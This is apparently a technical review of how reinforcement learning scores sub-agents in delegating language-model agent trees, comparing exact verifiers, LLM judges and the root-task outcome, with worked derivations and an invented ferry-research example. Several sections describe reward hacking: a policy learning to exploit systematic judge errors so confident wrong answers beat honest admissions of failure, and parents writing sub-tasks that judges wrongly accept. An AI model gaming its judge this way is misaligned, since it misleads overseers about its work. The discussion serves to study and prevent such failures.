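# Scoring sub-tasks without a verifier: language-model graders, learned judges and the root-task outcome as training signals

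## Agents that delegate, and sub-tasks nobody can check

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It reads the task, then repeatedly writes an action (such as a search query or a few lines of code) and receives the result, until it submits an answer. Everything it has read and written stays in its context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once, and on a long task the window fills up. One remedy is for the agent to delegate part of the work by writing it out as a separate task and starting a second agent on it. The second agent works in a fresh context window and returns a result that is usually much shorter than the record of searches that produced it.

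Several deployed products already work this way. *Spine* (2026) notes that two coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, let an agent start child agents and collect what they return. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites a reported 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps for Kimi K2.6, a system from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot has published how it trained an earlier version to coordinate sub-agents. Zhang found no public statement on whether OpenAI or Anthropic trains its tool to do the same.

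Training for it means giving each agent a score, and for most of the agents involved nobody has an obvious way to compute one.

### One policy at every node

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAO, a method that trains a single model to delegate to copies of itself. The agent works by writing Python and can call a function, `launch_subagent`, that starts a new copy of the model on whatever task the agent writes. That copy can launch further copies, up to a depth limit.

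The record of one attempt is therefore a tree, called the execution tree. Each node is one agent instance working on one assigned task, and its children are the agents it launched. The root task, at the top, comes from outside. Every other task is a sub-task, which one agent wrote for another during the attempt. The same policy (the model seen as a rule for choosing the next action) acts at every node, so the agent that writes a sub-task and the agent that carries it out share the same weights.

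### Learning from scored attempts

RAO uses reinforcement learning by policy gradient. The policy attempts the same task several times, something scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights so that the better attempts become likelier and the worse ones less likely. For $G$ attempts the adjustment is proportional to

$$\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(R^{(g)}-b^{(g)}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\!\left(\tau^{(g)}\right)$$

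Here $\tau^{(g)}$ is the trajectory, the full sequence of actions and results in attempt $g$, and $R^{(g)}$ is its reward. Moving the weights $\theta$ in the direction of the gradient term makes that trajectory more likely. The baseline $b^{(g)}$ is a reference score, and the reward minus the baseline is the advantage, which sets the sign and size of the update.

RAO's baseline for each attempt is the average reward of the *other* attempts at the same root task. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. Each successful attempt has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of +2/3, while each failed attempt has a baseline of 2/3 and an advantage of −2/3. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

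Subtracting this baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. The average stays the same because the baseline depends only on the other attempts, which the policy sampled independently, and the gradient term averages to zero when multiplied by something independent of the attempt. Gandhi and colleagues prove that this still holds when the trajectory belongs to a sub-agent deep in the tree. The proof works for any reward, including a mistaken one, so the baseline does not correct a wrong score given to a sub-agent.

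### The reward at a node

In a tree, each node has its own trajectory and needs its own reward. RAO computes it as

$$R_v = s_v + \lambda\,\frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{n}$$

Here $v$ is the node, $s_v$ is its success signal, and $s_1$ to $s_n$ are those of its $n$ immediate children. A success signal is a number between 0 and 1 that training treats as the measure of whether a node succeeded. The second term is a delegation bonus for the parent, based on how well its children did and scaled by $\lambda$. A node without children gets no bonus.

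Suppose a root node succeeds (signal 1) and launches three children, two of which succeed, with $\lambda = 0.4$. Its reward is 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. If the children launched no children of their own, their rewards are 1, 1 and 0. If the root nodes of the other attempts had an average reward of 0.9, the root's advantage is about +0.37, each successful child's is +0.1, and the failed child's is −0.9. All four advantages use the same baseline, although the children were doing quite different work from any root node.

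The bonus uses the children's success *rate* because, when Gandhi and colleagues tried a bonus on the raw count, it rewarded parents for launching needless easy sub-tasks. The bonus helps a policy that rarely delegates at the start of training, but they treat it as optional and set $\lambda$ to zero in two of their three main experiments.

Sub-agents in deep trees can also greatly outnumber roots and so dominate the update. RAO weights each trajectory by the inverse of how common its depth is in the batch. With one root and nine children, for example, the root would get a weight of 5 and each child about 0.56, so the weights at each level add up to 5.

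All of this assumes that a success signal is available. Gandhi and colleagues allow it to come from an exact verifier, a program that decides success without error, or from a judge, which can be any model that scores a node's work. Where neither is available, they allow a root-task proxy, which gives the node the success or failure of the whole attempt as its own. They used exact checks in TextCraft-Synth, a crafting game they built. In the other two main experiments, Oolong-Real and DeepDive, they used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to judge sub-tasks. The Oolong-Real questions are about very long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons sessions, and the DeepDive questions take many dependent web searches to answer.

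The trained agents did better than single agents trained without delegation on all three tasks. They succeeded on 40% of 50 held-out DeepDive questions, compared with 24% for the single agents, and their average score on Oolong-Real was 0.32, compared with 0.20. In the crafting game, with a context window of 8,000 tokens (word fragments), their success rate was 95%, compared with 24%. So a judge's signal is at least good enough to train on. But because these experiments only compare delegating with not delegating, they don't show how much better the research agents would have become with a perfect check on every sub-task.

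### Why a sub-task has no answer key

A root task normally comes with a way to check the result, such as reference answers for research questions or tests for coding tasks. The people who assembled the tasks supplied these checks once per task, before training began, and a person could review them.

An agent invents a sub-task in the middle of an attempt, and another agent starts working on it a moment later. In DeepDive the whole specification is a string of free text, and the child may return any kind of object the parent asks for, such as a price range, a list of candidate films, or a verdict on whether two sources describe the same person. No program written in advance can grade all of these. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), who build on RAO, also observe in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* that the sub-tasks an agent makes up are rarely checkable, even though the final result typically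 is.

Writing answer keys afterwards doesn't help much either, because the sub-tasks change from one attempt to the next. Given the same root question twice, the policy may split it by date the first time and by country the second. An answer key for the first split is useless for the second, and the policy writes new sub-tasks as it learns.

The variation also removes a comparison that policy gradient relies on. Other attempts at a root task show what score is typical, but a sub-task that occurred only once, in one tree, has no other attempts to compare with. Lyu and colleagues note that no matched comparison group exists below the root, and both they and Gandhi and colleagues use the root scores of other trees instead. This baseline is sound on average but noisy, because it reflects how hard the root question is, not how hard the sub-task was.

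The parent agent is also badly placed to check a sub-agent's work. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, the parent sees only the report a sub-agent sends back, not the steps behind it. If the report cites no sources, the parent cannot tell a well-supported finding from an invented one. The system therefore requires citations, which the parent can follow up, but they don't establish whether the finding is true.

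Even in coding, where tests are plentiful, a sub-task may have no test of its own. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a collection of 908 coding tasks in which a parent agent could hand one bounded piece of work to a child agent. The tests covered only the task as a whole. Each child's record inherited the parent's label, which *K2-Horizon* states is not an independent judgment of the child.

### Where exact checks do reach

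Intermediate work can be checked exactly when the task is designed for it. The clearest example is TextCraft-Synth, where an agent starts with an inventory of ingredients and must craft target items from synthetic recipes, many of which need other crafted items first. To delegate, the agent gives a child agent a list of items and counts, such as four of one and three of another, and a program checks success by comparing the inventory with the list. The agent still chooses its sub-tasks during the attempt, but it can only choose ones that a program can check, and a research agent under the same restriction could delegate very little.

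A second approach is to save states of the environment and compare later attempts with them. In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) train two models against each other, a proposer and a solver. The proposer explores an environment, carries out a task it makes up, and marks intermediate steps as it completes them. At each mark, the system saves what has changed since the start. The solver then attempts the task from the same starting point without seeing the marks. If its final state matches the proposer's, it gets a reward of 1. Otherwise, its reward is the fraction of the saved intermediate states that it reached at any time during the attempt.

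Partial credit of this kind matters most on hard tasks. With a success rate of 1% and 16 attempts per task, a pass-or-fail reward gives every attempt the same score about 85% of the time, which makes the update zero. Liu and colleagues calculate that getting this figure under 5% would require at least 299 attempts per task. Adding checkpoints raised success from 66% to 84% on the household environment ALFWorld, and from 46% to 60% on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone-style apps. Some of that gain may come from a change in the tasks, because the proposer also earned reward for marking steps and so built different ones.

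Comparing states correctly can still produce the wrong score if the saved state doesn't match the step's description. In one AppWorld example, the proposer marked the step "create a playlist and add relevant songs" just after creating the playlist, before adding any songs. The saved state is therefore an empty playlist, and a solver that creates an empty playlist earns full credit for the step.

There is a more basic obstacle to borrowing this method for delegation. The reference state exists because the proposer has already done the step. An agent delegates work that nobody has done yet, so at the moment it writes the sub-task there is no finished version to compare with. (The solver in Explorer-Zero doesn't delegate anything; the checkpoints divide up the work of a single agent.)

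Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, check statements instead of states. Their method, verifiable process supervision, first fine-tunes a model on 10,000 worked chess analyses in a fixed format, so that claims such as "this move captures a pawn" or "this move gives Black an 87% chance of winning" appear in predictable places. During reinforcement learning, a program extracts the claims and compares them with the rules of chess and the output of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. The model earns reward for accurate claims as well as for a good final move.

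They compared claim checking with training on the final move alone, which uses a whole-task outcome in place of a check on the parts. The two methods picked the best move about equally often (53.4% against 53.6% for one 8-billion-parameter model), but outcome-only training made the analysis worse than it had been before reinforcement learning. The average error in that model's claimed win rates rose from 0.31 to 0.45, while claim checking reduced it to 0.22. A second model trained on outcomes alone chose a move that contradicted its own win-rate estimates in nearly 70% of positions. On school arithmetic problems, final answers were right 76% of the time under either method, but 66% of arithmetic steps were correct with outcome-only training, compared with 91% with claim checking.

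So a policy can learn to get the right answer while making errors in the intermediate steps. These were claims inside one model's reasoning. The same drift may or may not occur between agents, but an outcome reward would do nothing to prevent it.

Claim checking, when it is available, adds little training time. It lengthened a training step from about 610 seconds to 630, whereas a version that used GPT-4o-mini to grade the reasoning took around 25% longer in total and produced reasoning that two other language models rated lower. The added time was small because the positions were fixed, so Kim and colleagues could run the engine on all of them before training started. Nobody can prepare answers this way for questions that an agent comes up with during training.

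### Four sub-agents and two runs

Open-ended research is therefore where substitutes for a verifier are needed, and an invented example makes them easier to compare. The root question is which shipyard built the ferry that a small Baltic company lost in a storm in 1953. The main agent launches four sub-agents.

| Sub-agent | Assigned sub-task | What it returns | True node success | Use for the root question |
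|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Find the name of the lost ferry | The correct name, with a page from a ship register | 1 | Useful |
| B | Find out which yard built it | The wrong yard, stated with confidence | 0 | Misleading |
| C | Find out how many passengers it carried | The correct number | 1 | None |
| D | Find the company's own fleet list | A statement that it could not find the list | 0 | None |

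True node success records whether a node did its assigned task. C did its task, and the irrelevant question was its parent's fault. D failed but reported the failure honestly, which does less damage than B's error.

In run 1 the main agent looks up A's ferry in a second register, finds the right yard, discards B's report and answers correctly. In run 2 it receives the same four reports, copies B's yard into its answer and gets the question wrong.

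Mixtures like this occur in practice. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, note that successful runs can contain misleading reports and failed runs can contain useful ones. They had a language model label the reports in their own research system as helpful, neutral or harmful. Before reinforcement learning, it labelled 27% of the reports helpful and 13% harmful, leaving about 60% neutral. By their definitions, A's report is helpful, B's is harmful, and C's and D's are neutral.

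If this question had an exact verifier, it would give the four sub-agents 1, 0, 1 and 0 in both runs, since their work was the same in both. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the main agent would earn 1.2 in run 1 and 0.2 in run 2. Half of that 0.2 would come from C's passenger count.

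## What it means for a success signal to be faithful

An exact verifier would score the four sub-agents in the ferry example 1, 0, 1 and 0. Any substitute produces its own four scores, so we need a standard for comparing substitutes. Gandhi and colleagues give one in passing when they write that RAO's credit assignment becomes more faithful as the success signal more accurately reflects whether a node succeeded at its own task. Faithfulness is therefore how accurately the signal reflects the node's own success, regardless of whether the root task succeeded or how the node did its work.

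### Three targets

A designer might reasonably want a score to track whether the node did its assigned task, whether its output helped the root task, or whether the node worked in an acceptable way.

The prompts that Gandhi and colleagues wrote for GPT-5-mini combine two of these. On Oolong-Real, the judge must fail a sub-agent that found its answer by string matching, even if the answer is right, because string matching is unreliable in general. The sub-agent has to read the text itself or give it to sub-agents that read it. On DeepDive, the judge must fail a correct answer if the sub-agent got it by forwarding nearly its whole task to a child. A score of 0 can therefore mean a wrong answer or a right answer reached by a forbidden method.

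The ferry example shows how far the targets can diverge if we also suppose that C copied its passenger number from a search snippet without opening the page, and that D searched several archives before giving up.

| Sub-agent | Did its assigned task | Effect on the chance of a right root answer | Worked acceptably |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ferry's name) | Yes | Raised it | Yes |
| B (wrong yard) | No | Lowered it | No |
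| C (passenger count) | Yes | None | No |
| D (no fleet list) | No | None | Yes |

Judged by the assigned task, A and C tie for first place. Judged by help to the root task, A leads, C and D tie behind it, and B comes last. Judged by conduct, A and D tie for first. (Gandhi and colleagues treat conduct as an extra condition on top of a correct answer, so under a rule like theirs D would still get 0, and C would too.)

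A judge that accepts A and C and rejects B and D makes no errors when scored on the assigned task. It does no better than chance when scored on conduct, because it accepts one of the two good workers and one of the two bad ones. A judge's error rate is therefore defined only relative to a chosen target. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect verifiers, makes the same point about mathematics, where accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false acceptance if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning.

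In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, Zhang (2026) likewise objects to merging plausibility, predictive value and causal contribution into one number called "credit". Of 42 methods Zhang examined closely, 32 address the problem that nobody can check intermediate steps. In Zhang's view, judges' scores for such steps are proxies until someone calibrates them against what happens when the step changes.

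### Faithful to the node, correct for the root

A faithful signal is not necessarily the one that improves root reward fastest, even though training usually aims to improve performance on root tasks.

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, call a signal gradient-correct if the average update it gives an agent equals the gradient of the whole system's reward with respect to that agent. For a node $v$ in an execution tree, with trajectory $\tau_v$ and success signal $s_v$, this means

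$$\mathbb{E}\left[s_v\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_v)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[s_{\text{root}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_v)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attempts and $s_{\text{root}}$ is the success of the root task. The right-hand side is the part of the root-reward gradient that runs through node $v$'s choices. Using the root outcome as every node's signal satisfies the equation trivially, because the two sides become identical. Yet that signal can be very unfaithful: in run 1 it would give B's wrong answer a 1.

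An exact check on each sub-task, by contrast, is perfectly faithful. But C's passenger count cannot affect the answer about the shipyard, so the right-hand side is zero for C, while the left-hand side pushes the policy towards counting passengers correctly. This may still help, since the policy will use the same weights on other questions where a passenger count matters. RAO deliberately trains for this, with an objective that averages reward over the tasks at every depth of the tree, including those the policy wrote for itself.

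When agents compete, rewarding each one's own success can harm the system. Ben-Gal and Tong consider two agents that answer the same question and a router that submits the first agent's answer 80% of the time. If both answers are right, removing the first agent would not lower the system's reward, but a rule that rewards whichever agent the router picked still gives the first agent 0.8 on average. They prove that training on this rule improves each agent's expected reward from being picked, and that the rule's error as a guide to the system's reward equals the reward the agent takes from its competitors.

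An error of this kind is a bias, which means the average update differs from the right one and collecting more attempts doesn't bring it closer. Variance is the scatter of individual updates around their average, which more attempts reduce. Bias is relative to a goal, so the same signal can be unbiased for node success and biased for root reward.

### Why a constant drops out

Some wrong scores cause no bias at all, because of a property of the gradient term. The probabilities of all possible trajectories add up to 1, so making some likelier must make others less likely by the same total amount. In symbols,

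$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right]=\sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)=\nabla_\theta\sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Multiply the gradient term by any fixed number and it still averages to zero.

Gandhi and colleagues use this fact to prove their lemma about RAO's baseline. The baseline comes from other, independently sampled trees, so it behaves like a fixed number for any node in this tree. Ben-Gal and Tong prove a more general version, in which the baseline may even use other agents' outputs, as long as its average doesn't depend on the agent's own output. Gandhi and colleagues concede that RAO's baseline may not be the least noisy one, but with it they don't need a second model to predict scores.

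The lemma doesn't show that the average update follows the gradient of root reward. It also describes an idealised version of the training. In practice, Gandhi and colleagues allowed attempts to be up to three batches out of date and used a CISPO-type objective, which caps the weights that correct for this.

The lemma does cover a judge that is too generous to everyone. For example, a child might do its sub-task well half the time and badly the other half. A single parameter in the model controls which it does, with a gradient term of +0.5 for good work and −0.5 for bad work. The baseline from the other roots is 0.3. A strict judge gives good work 0.6 and bad work 0, and a lenient one adds 0.3 to both.

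| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of good work | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Advantage of bad work | −0.3 | 0 |
| Update after good work | +0.15 | +0.30 |
| Update after bad work | +0.15 | 0 |
| Average update | +0.15 | +0.15 |

A positive update makes good work more likely. The average update is the same under both judges, but individual updates vary more under the lenient one. If that judge added 0.4 instead of 0.3, bad work would have an advantage of +0.1, and each bad attempt would make bad work slightly more likely. The average update would still be +0.15, because good attempts would produce larger updates in the other direction.

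Ben-Gal and Tong's theory gives the size of the extra noise by splitting the variance of an update into a part that no baseline can remove, a part due to the gap between the actual baseline and the best one, and a part due to noise in the signal itself. In the example, the best baseline for the lenient judge is its average score of 0.6, but the actual baseline is 0.3. The squared gap times the squared gradient term is 0.09 × 0.25, or 0.0225, which is the whole variance of the lenient judge's updates.

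Two things limit this result. Scores cannot go above 1, so a judge that already scores good work near 1 can become more lenient mainly by raising its scores for bad work, which narrows the gap between the two. The result also applies to the child's own update, not its parent's. Under RAO's delegation bonus with $\lambda = 0.4$, an extra 0.3 for every child adds 0.12 to the reward of any node that delegates and nothing to a node that does the work itself, which biases the parent towards delegating.

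### Random errors shrink the update

Real judges also make mistakes that differ from one attempt to the next. Take a judge that gives 0 or 1. Let $a$ be its hit rate, the chance that it accepts successful work, and $b$ its false-acceptance rate, the chance that it accepts failed work. (This $b$ has nothing to do with the baseline.) Assume that both are fixed and that, once we know whether the node succeeded, nothing else about the attempt affects the verdict. Writing $s$ for true node success and $\tilde{s}$ for the verdict,

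$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{s}\mid s]=a\,s+b\,(1-s)=b+(a-b)\,s$$

Multiplying by the gradient term and averaging removes the constant $b$, as before. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde{s}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\right]=(a-b)\;\mathbb{E}\left[s\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

So as long as $a$ exceeds $b$, the average update points in the same direction as it would under an exact verifier, but its size is multiplied by $a-b$, which statisticians call Youden's index.

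With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, successful work scores 0.9 on average and failed work 0.2, and the update is 70% of its full size. Raising the learning rate can make up for the lost size, but not for the noise. If half of all attempts succeed, estimating the update's direction equally well takes about twice as many attempts with this judge as with an exact verifier. If only 5% succeed, it takes nearly eight times as many, because most of the work the judge accepts is then failed work. These are rough figures that assume the baseline is the average score and the gradient term is equally large for good and bad work.

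When $a = b$, the verdict is independent of success, and the update is pure noise. Such a judge can still look accurate. If 90% of the work is good and the judge accepts a random 90% of all work, its verdicts are correct 82% of the time but carry no information about success. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of faithfulness, and the two rates are needed separately.

When $a$ is below $b$, the update reverses. A judge that accepts 30% of successful work and 60% of failed work makes failure more likely, at 30% of the full rate. This could happen if the judge accepts confident reports more often and the careful sub-agents are the ones that hedge. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same three regimes, and in its code-generation experiments, learning turns into unlearning where $a-b$ crosses zero.

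Even in the good regime, the exact factor depends on the training method. Unlike RAO's formula, many methods divide each advantage by the spread of scores in its group, and noise changes that spread. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show that clipping, a common limit on the size of updates, also breaks the simple scaling. Training programs also often penalise the policy for moving away from its starting model, and this penalty keeps its full strength while the signal shrinks. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the policy then settles at a strictly lower success rate, however long training lasts.

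### When the errors are not random

The derivation assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same for every task. El Mansouri and colleagues let them vary, and each task's update is then multiplied by its own value of $a - b$. Suppose a judge has $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.15$ on simple lookups, but $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$ on questions that combine many sources. The factors are 0.8 and 0.3. The update for each kind of task still points in the right direction, but lookups get about 2.7 times the weight they should have relative to the harder questions.

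A judge's error rate can vary with the difficulty of the problem and with the language. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check answers without a reference solution and found that they recognised correct answers less often on hard problems. The models tended to solve the problem themselves and compare, so they rejected correct answers when their own solutions were wrong. Gupta and Joshi, summarising these results, report that the models rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) points out that a checker with few errors overall can still recognise correct answers at different rates in Japanese, English and Chinese, and that no single correction factor can fix this.

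Delegation makes the problem worse because the parent chooses the sub-task. If the judge's false-acceptance rate varies between tasks, the child can't change the rate it faces, but the parent can raise its own reward by writing sub-tasks on which the judge accepts more failures. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a parent whose only child fails still receives an average bonus of 0.06 if the judge accepts 15% of failures on that kind of task, and 0.2 if it accepts 50%.

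The derivation also assumes that the verdict depends only on whether the work succeeded. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls errors random when this holds and systematic when they depend on the task or the answer, for example on a keyword. A policy can learn to cause systematic errors but not random ones.

B and D illustrate this. Both failed, but B gave a confident wrong answer and D honestly admitted failure. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of failed reports written in B's style and 10% of those written in D's. On average B scores 0.6 and D scores 0.1, so training makes confident wrong answers more likely and honest admissions less likely. This problem doesn't show in the overall figures. If the two styles are equally common among failed reports, $b$ is 0.35, and with $a = 0.9$ the factor is 0.55, which looks acceptable. But because $b$ now varies with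 the trajectory, it no longer drops out of the average, and the remaining term pushes training towards the kind of failure that the judge accepts.

As the policy moves towards B's style, $b$ rises from 0.35 to 0.6 and the factor falls to 0.3, even though the judge itself hasn't changed. The rates measured before training no longer hold. Egashira and colleagues saw an extreme case in controlled arithmetic experiments, where the false-acceptance rate of a checker that accepted near misses rose to almost 1 by about step 50.

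The rates can also change without any exploitation, because the policy's work improves. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, while strong ones tend to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. If the hit rate were 0.9 for both, the factor would be 0.58 for the weaker model and 0.07 for the stronger one. The study compared two different models rather than one model before and after training, so it only suggests how a policy's own progress might affect its judge's error rates. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

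### A badly worded sub-task

Whether a node truly succeeded is not always a settled fact, though all of this assumes it is. Suppose the main agent needs the name of the shipyard but writes "Find out where the ferry was built." The sub-agent replies "Gothenburg" and cites a good source. The reply is true but useless to the main agent, because Gothenburg had several yards.

The sub-agent succeeded under the definition of faithfulness, because its assigned task was the sentence it received. A judge that gives it a 0 is wrong. Success is defined this way because the sub-agent saw only the text. If the parent had wanted the city, the same reply to the same sentence would have earned a 1, and the sub-agent could not have told the two situations apart.

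One argument for scoring the intent instead is that the child would learn what parents usually mean, and would perhaps return both the city and the yard, as a thoughtful colleague would. But it would also learn to pad its reports in case the parent wanted something else, and the fault would still lie with the parent that wrote the vague request. The distinction between parent and child matters less when one policy plays both roles, though the update still has to reach the trajectory in which the policy wrote that request.

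Gupta and Joshi distinguish verifier error, where the judge applies the standard wrongly, from specification error, where the standard itself is wrong. A more accurate judge fixes only verifier error. In practice, the standard may depend on what the judge's prompt includes. A judge that sees only the sub-task can score a result only against the sub-task's wording, but one that also sees the parent's reasoning can score it against the intent.

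Scoring the child against the task as worded also gives the parent a perverse incentive under RAO's delegation bonus. If the parent had only this child, it would earn the full bonus of 0.4 for a request that returned nothing useful, and only its own success signal could penalize it for how it worded the task.

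## Giving every node the root task's outcome

The simplest substitute for a verifier is the root-task proxy, which sets $s_v = s_{\text{root}}$ for every node $v$. Because the nodes also share a baseline, they all get the same advantage. The proxy doesn't judge sub-tasks, so it can be used however well or badly a parent words them.

In the ferry example, all four sub-agents therefore get a 1 in run 1, even though B has the wrong yard and D has no fleet list. In run 2, all four get a 0, even though A's report is correct.

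If the two runs make up the whole group, these seemingly arbitrary scores give every node an advantage of +1 in run 1 and −1 in run 2. Sub-agents A, B, C and D did the same work both times, so each one's two updates cancel. Only the main agent behaved differently, so its updates don't cancel. They make it more likely to look the ferry up in a second register and less likely to copy a yard unchecked. In real training, no sub-agent repeats its work exactly, so the sub-agents' updates cancel only on average, over many attempts.

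### Why the average update is right

The policy chooses the actions at every node, and the environment (search engines, web pages, files) supplies the results. The probability of a whole tree $T$ is therefore a product,

$$p_\theta(T)=e(T)\prod_{v\in T}\pi_\theta(\tau_v)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(\tau_v)$ is the probability of the actions that node $v$ chose, given what it had read, and $e(T)$ collects the probabilities of the environment's responses, which don't depend on the weights. Let $J$ be the average success of the root task. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$,

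$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_T s_{\text{root}}(T)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(T)=\mathbb{E}\Big[s_{\text{root}}\sum_{v\in T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_v)\Big]$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and $e(T)$ drops out. This leaves one term per node, each multiplied by $s_{\text{root}}$. Giving every node the root outcome reproduces this expression exactly, so the proxy is gradient-correct. Ben-Gal and Tong call this rule shared reward and get the same result for systems in which each agent has its own weights.

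The proxy gives the root gradient only if RAO's delegation bonus is turned off ($\lambda = 0$). With $\lambda = 0.4$, a root that delegates and succeeds would earn 1.4, while a root that succeeds alone would earn 1, whether or not the delegation had helped.

### Costs and incentives

Using the root task's outcome as a proxy score for every node needs no extra model calls, because the program has to check the root answer anyway. A sub-agent also can't raise its score by writing a report that merely looks good to a judge, since no judge reads it.

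The proxy can also separate two kinds of failure that an exact verifier scores alike, such as B's and D's. If the main agent reaches the right answer in 50% of attempts after a confident wrong report and in 80% after an honest admission of failure, those percentages are the average scores for the two kinds of report, so training favours the honest one.

Sharing the outcome also gives agents a reason to help each other. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a small organisation, in which one agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. All the agents use the same weights, and every token they write gets the same advantage, with no estimate of each agent's contribution. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, and the share of attempts in which one agent reviewed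 another's work rose from 40% to 67%. An agent rewarded only for its own assignment would have had little reason to review the others' work.

This is the best evidence so far that a shared outcome is enough to train a team of agents. It doesn't show that the shared outcome is the best signal, because Zarov and colleagues didn't train a comparison model with individual credit. They also added a penalty for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed, so the outcome alone did not teach the model to use a team.

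The policy can still cheat under this proxy by exploiting a weak check on the root task. Zarov and colleagues ran into problems, including reward hacking and incomplete task specifications, with nearly all the public training environments they used. For their tasks scored by rubric, a language model determined the root outcome.

### The luck of the other agents

The root outcome is a noisy proxy for the quality of a sub-agent's work. Each sub-agent's update depends on $s_{\text{root}}$, and most of the variation in $s_{\text{root}}$ usually comes from what the other agents did. In run 2, A did good work but received a 0 because of a decision that the main agent made later. This noise averages out over enough attempts, but larger trees need more of them.

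Ben-Gal and Tong measured this growth on school mathematics problems, in systems where several agents answer and a router submits one of the answers. They compared shared reward with a contribution signal, which subtracts an estimate of what the system would have earned without the agent. For one agent role, the contribution signal had 41% of the noise of shared reward with three agents, 15% with six and 9% with nine.

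Noise limits how large a training step can safely be. In the nine-agent systems, agents trained on shared reward gained 2.8 percentage points in accuracy at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. At twice that rate they lost 11.7 points on average, and 4 of the 10 lost more than 5 points. None of the agents trained on the contribution signal lost more than 5 points at the doubled rate. With only three agents, though, there was no clear difference between the signals in training, and shared reward had the highest average gain (4.6 points, against 3.3 and 3.4 for two contribution signals).

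In the survey of orchestration traces, Zhang calls the general problem "credit diffusion". When many decisions share one final reward, each decision's effect becomes harder to distinguish from noise as the trace gets longer. Zhang argues this informally and gives no rate at which it happens.

Larger batches are the obvious remedy. Zarov and colleagues used 16 attempts per task and batches that grew from 200 groups to as many as 900. Wu and colleagues used four attempts per question, and their shared-credit baseline fell from 72.5% to 71.0% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. The two projects differ in too many other ways to tell whether batch size explains the drop.

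### The root outcome as a judge of one node

How much information the proxy carries about a node depends on how the sub-tasks fit together. We can treat the root outcome as a judge that accepts a node's work whenever the root task succeeds, and compute its hit rate $a$ and false-acceptance rate $b$. As before, the judge's errors multiply the update by $a-b$.

Suppose a root task succeeds only if all four of its sub-tasks do, and the policy solves each sub-task 80% of the time, independently of the others. When one sub-task succeeds, the root succeeds with probability $a = 0.8^3 = 0.512$, because the other three must also succeed. When that sub-task fails, the root always fails, so $b = 0$ and the gap is 0.512.

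Now suppose that a parent gives the same search to three sub-agents and any one success is enough. If a given node succeeds, so does the root, and $a = 1$. If it fails, the root still succeeds unless the other two also fail, so $b = 1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$. The gap $a - b$ is 0.04.

With $n$ sub-tasks and a success rate of $p$, the gap is $p^{\,n-1}$ if all are required and $(1-p)^{n-1}$ if any one suffices. In both cases, it is the probability that the other nodes' outcomes make the root's outcome depend on this node. The table also gives a rough estimate of how many attempts the proxy needs to estimate a node's update as well as an exact verifier would, under the same assumptions as the earlier estimates for noisy judges.

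| Sub-tasks | Each solved | Hit rate | False-acceptance rate | Gap | Attempts needed, relative to an exact verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, all required | 80% | 0.512 | 0 | 0.512 | 6 times |
| Four, all required | 20% | 0.008 | 0 | 0.008 | 156 times |
| Three, any one suffices | 80% | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 31 times |
| Three, any one suffices | 20% | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 4 times |

So the proxy can work well for a tree at one stage of training and poorly at another. Required sub-tasks give almost no signal while the policy is weak, because something else nearly always goes wrong, but the signal improves as the policy does. Redundant sub-tasks give a good signal at first, which fades as the policy improves. If three redundant searches each succeed 80% of the time, the root succeeds 99.2% of the time. With eight attempts per question, the number that RAO uses, about 94% of groups would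 contain only successes and produce no update.

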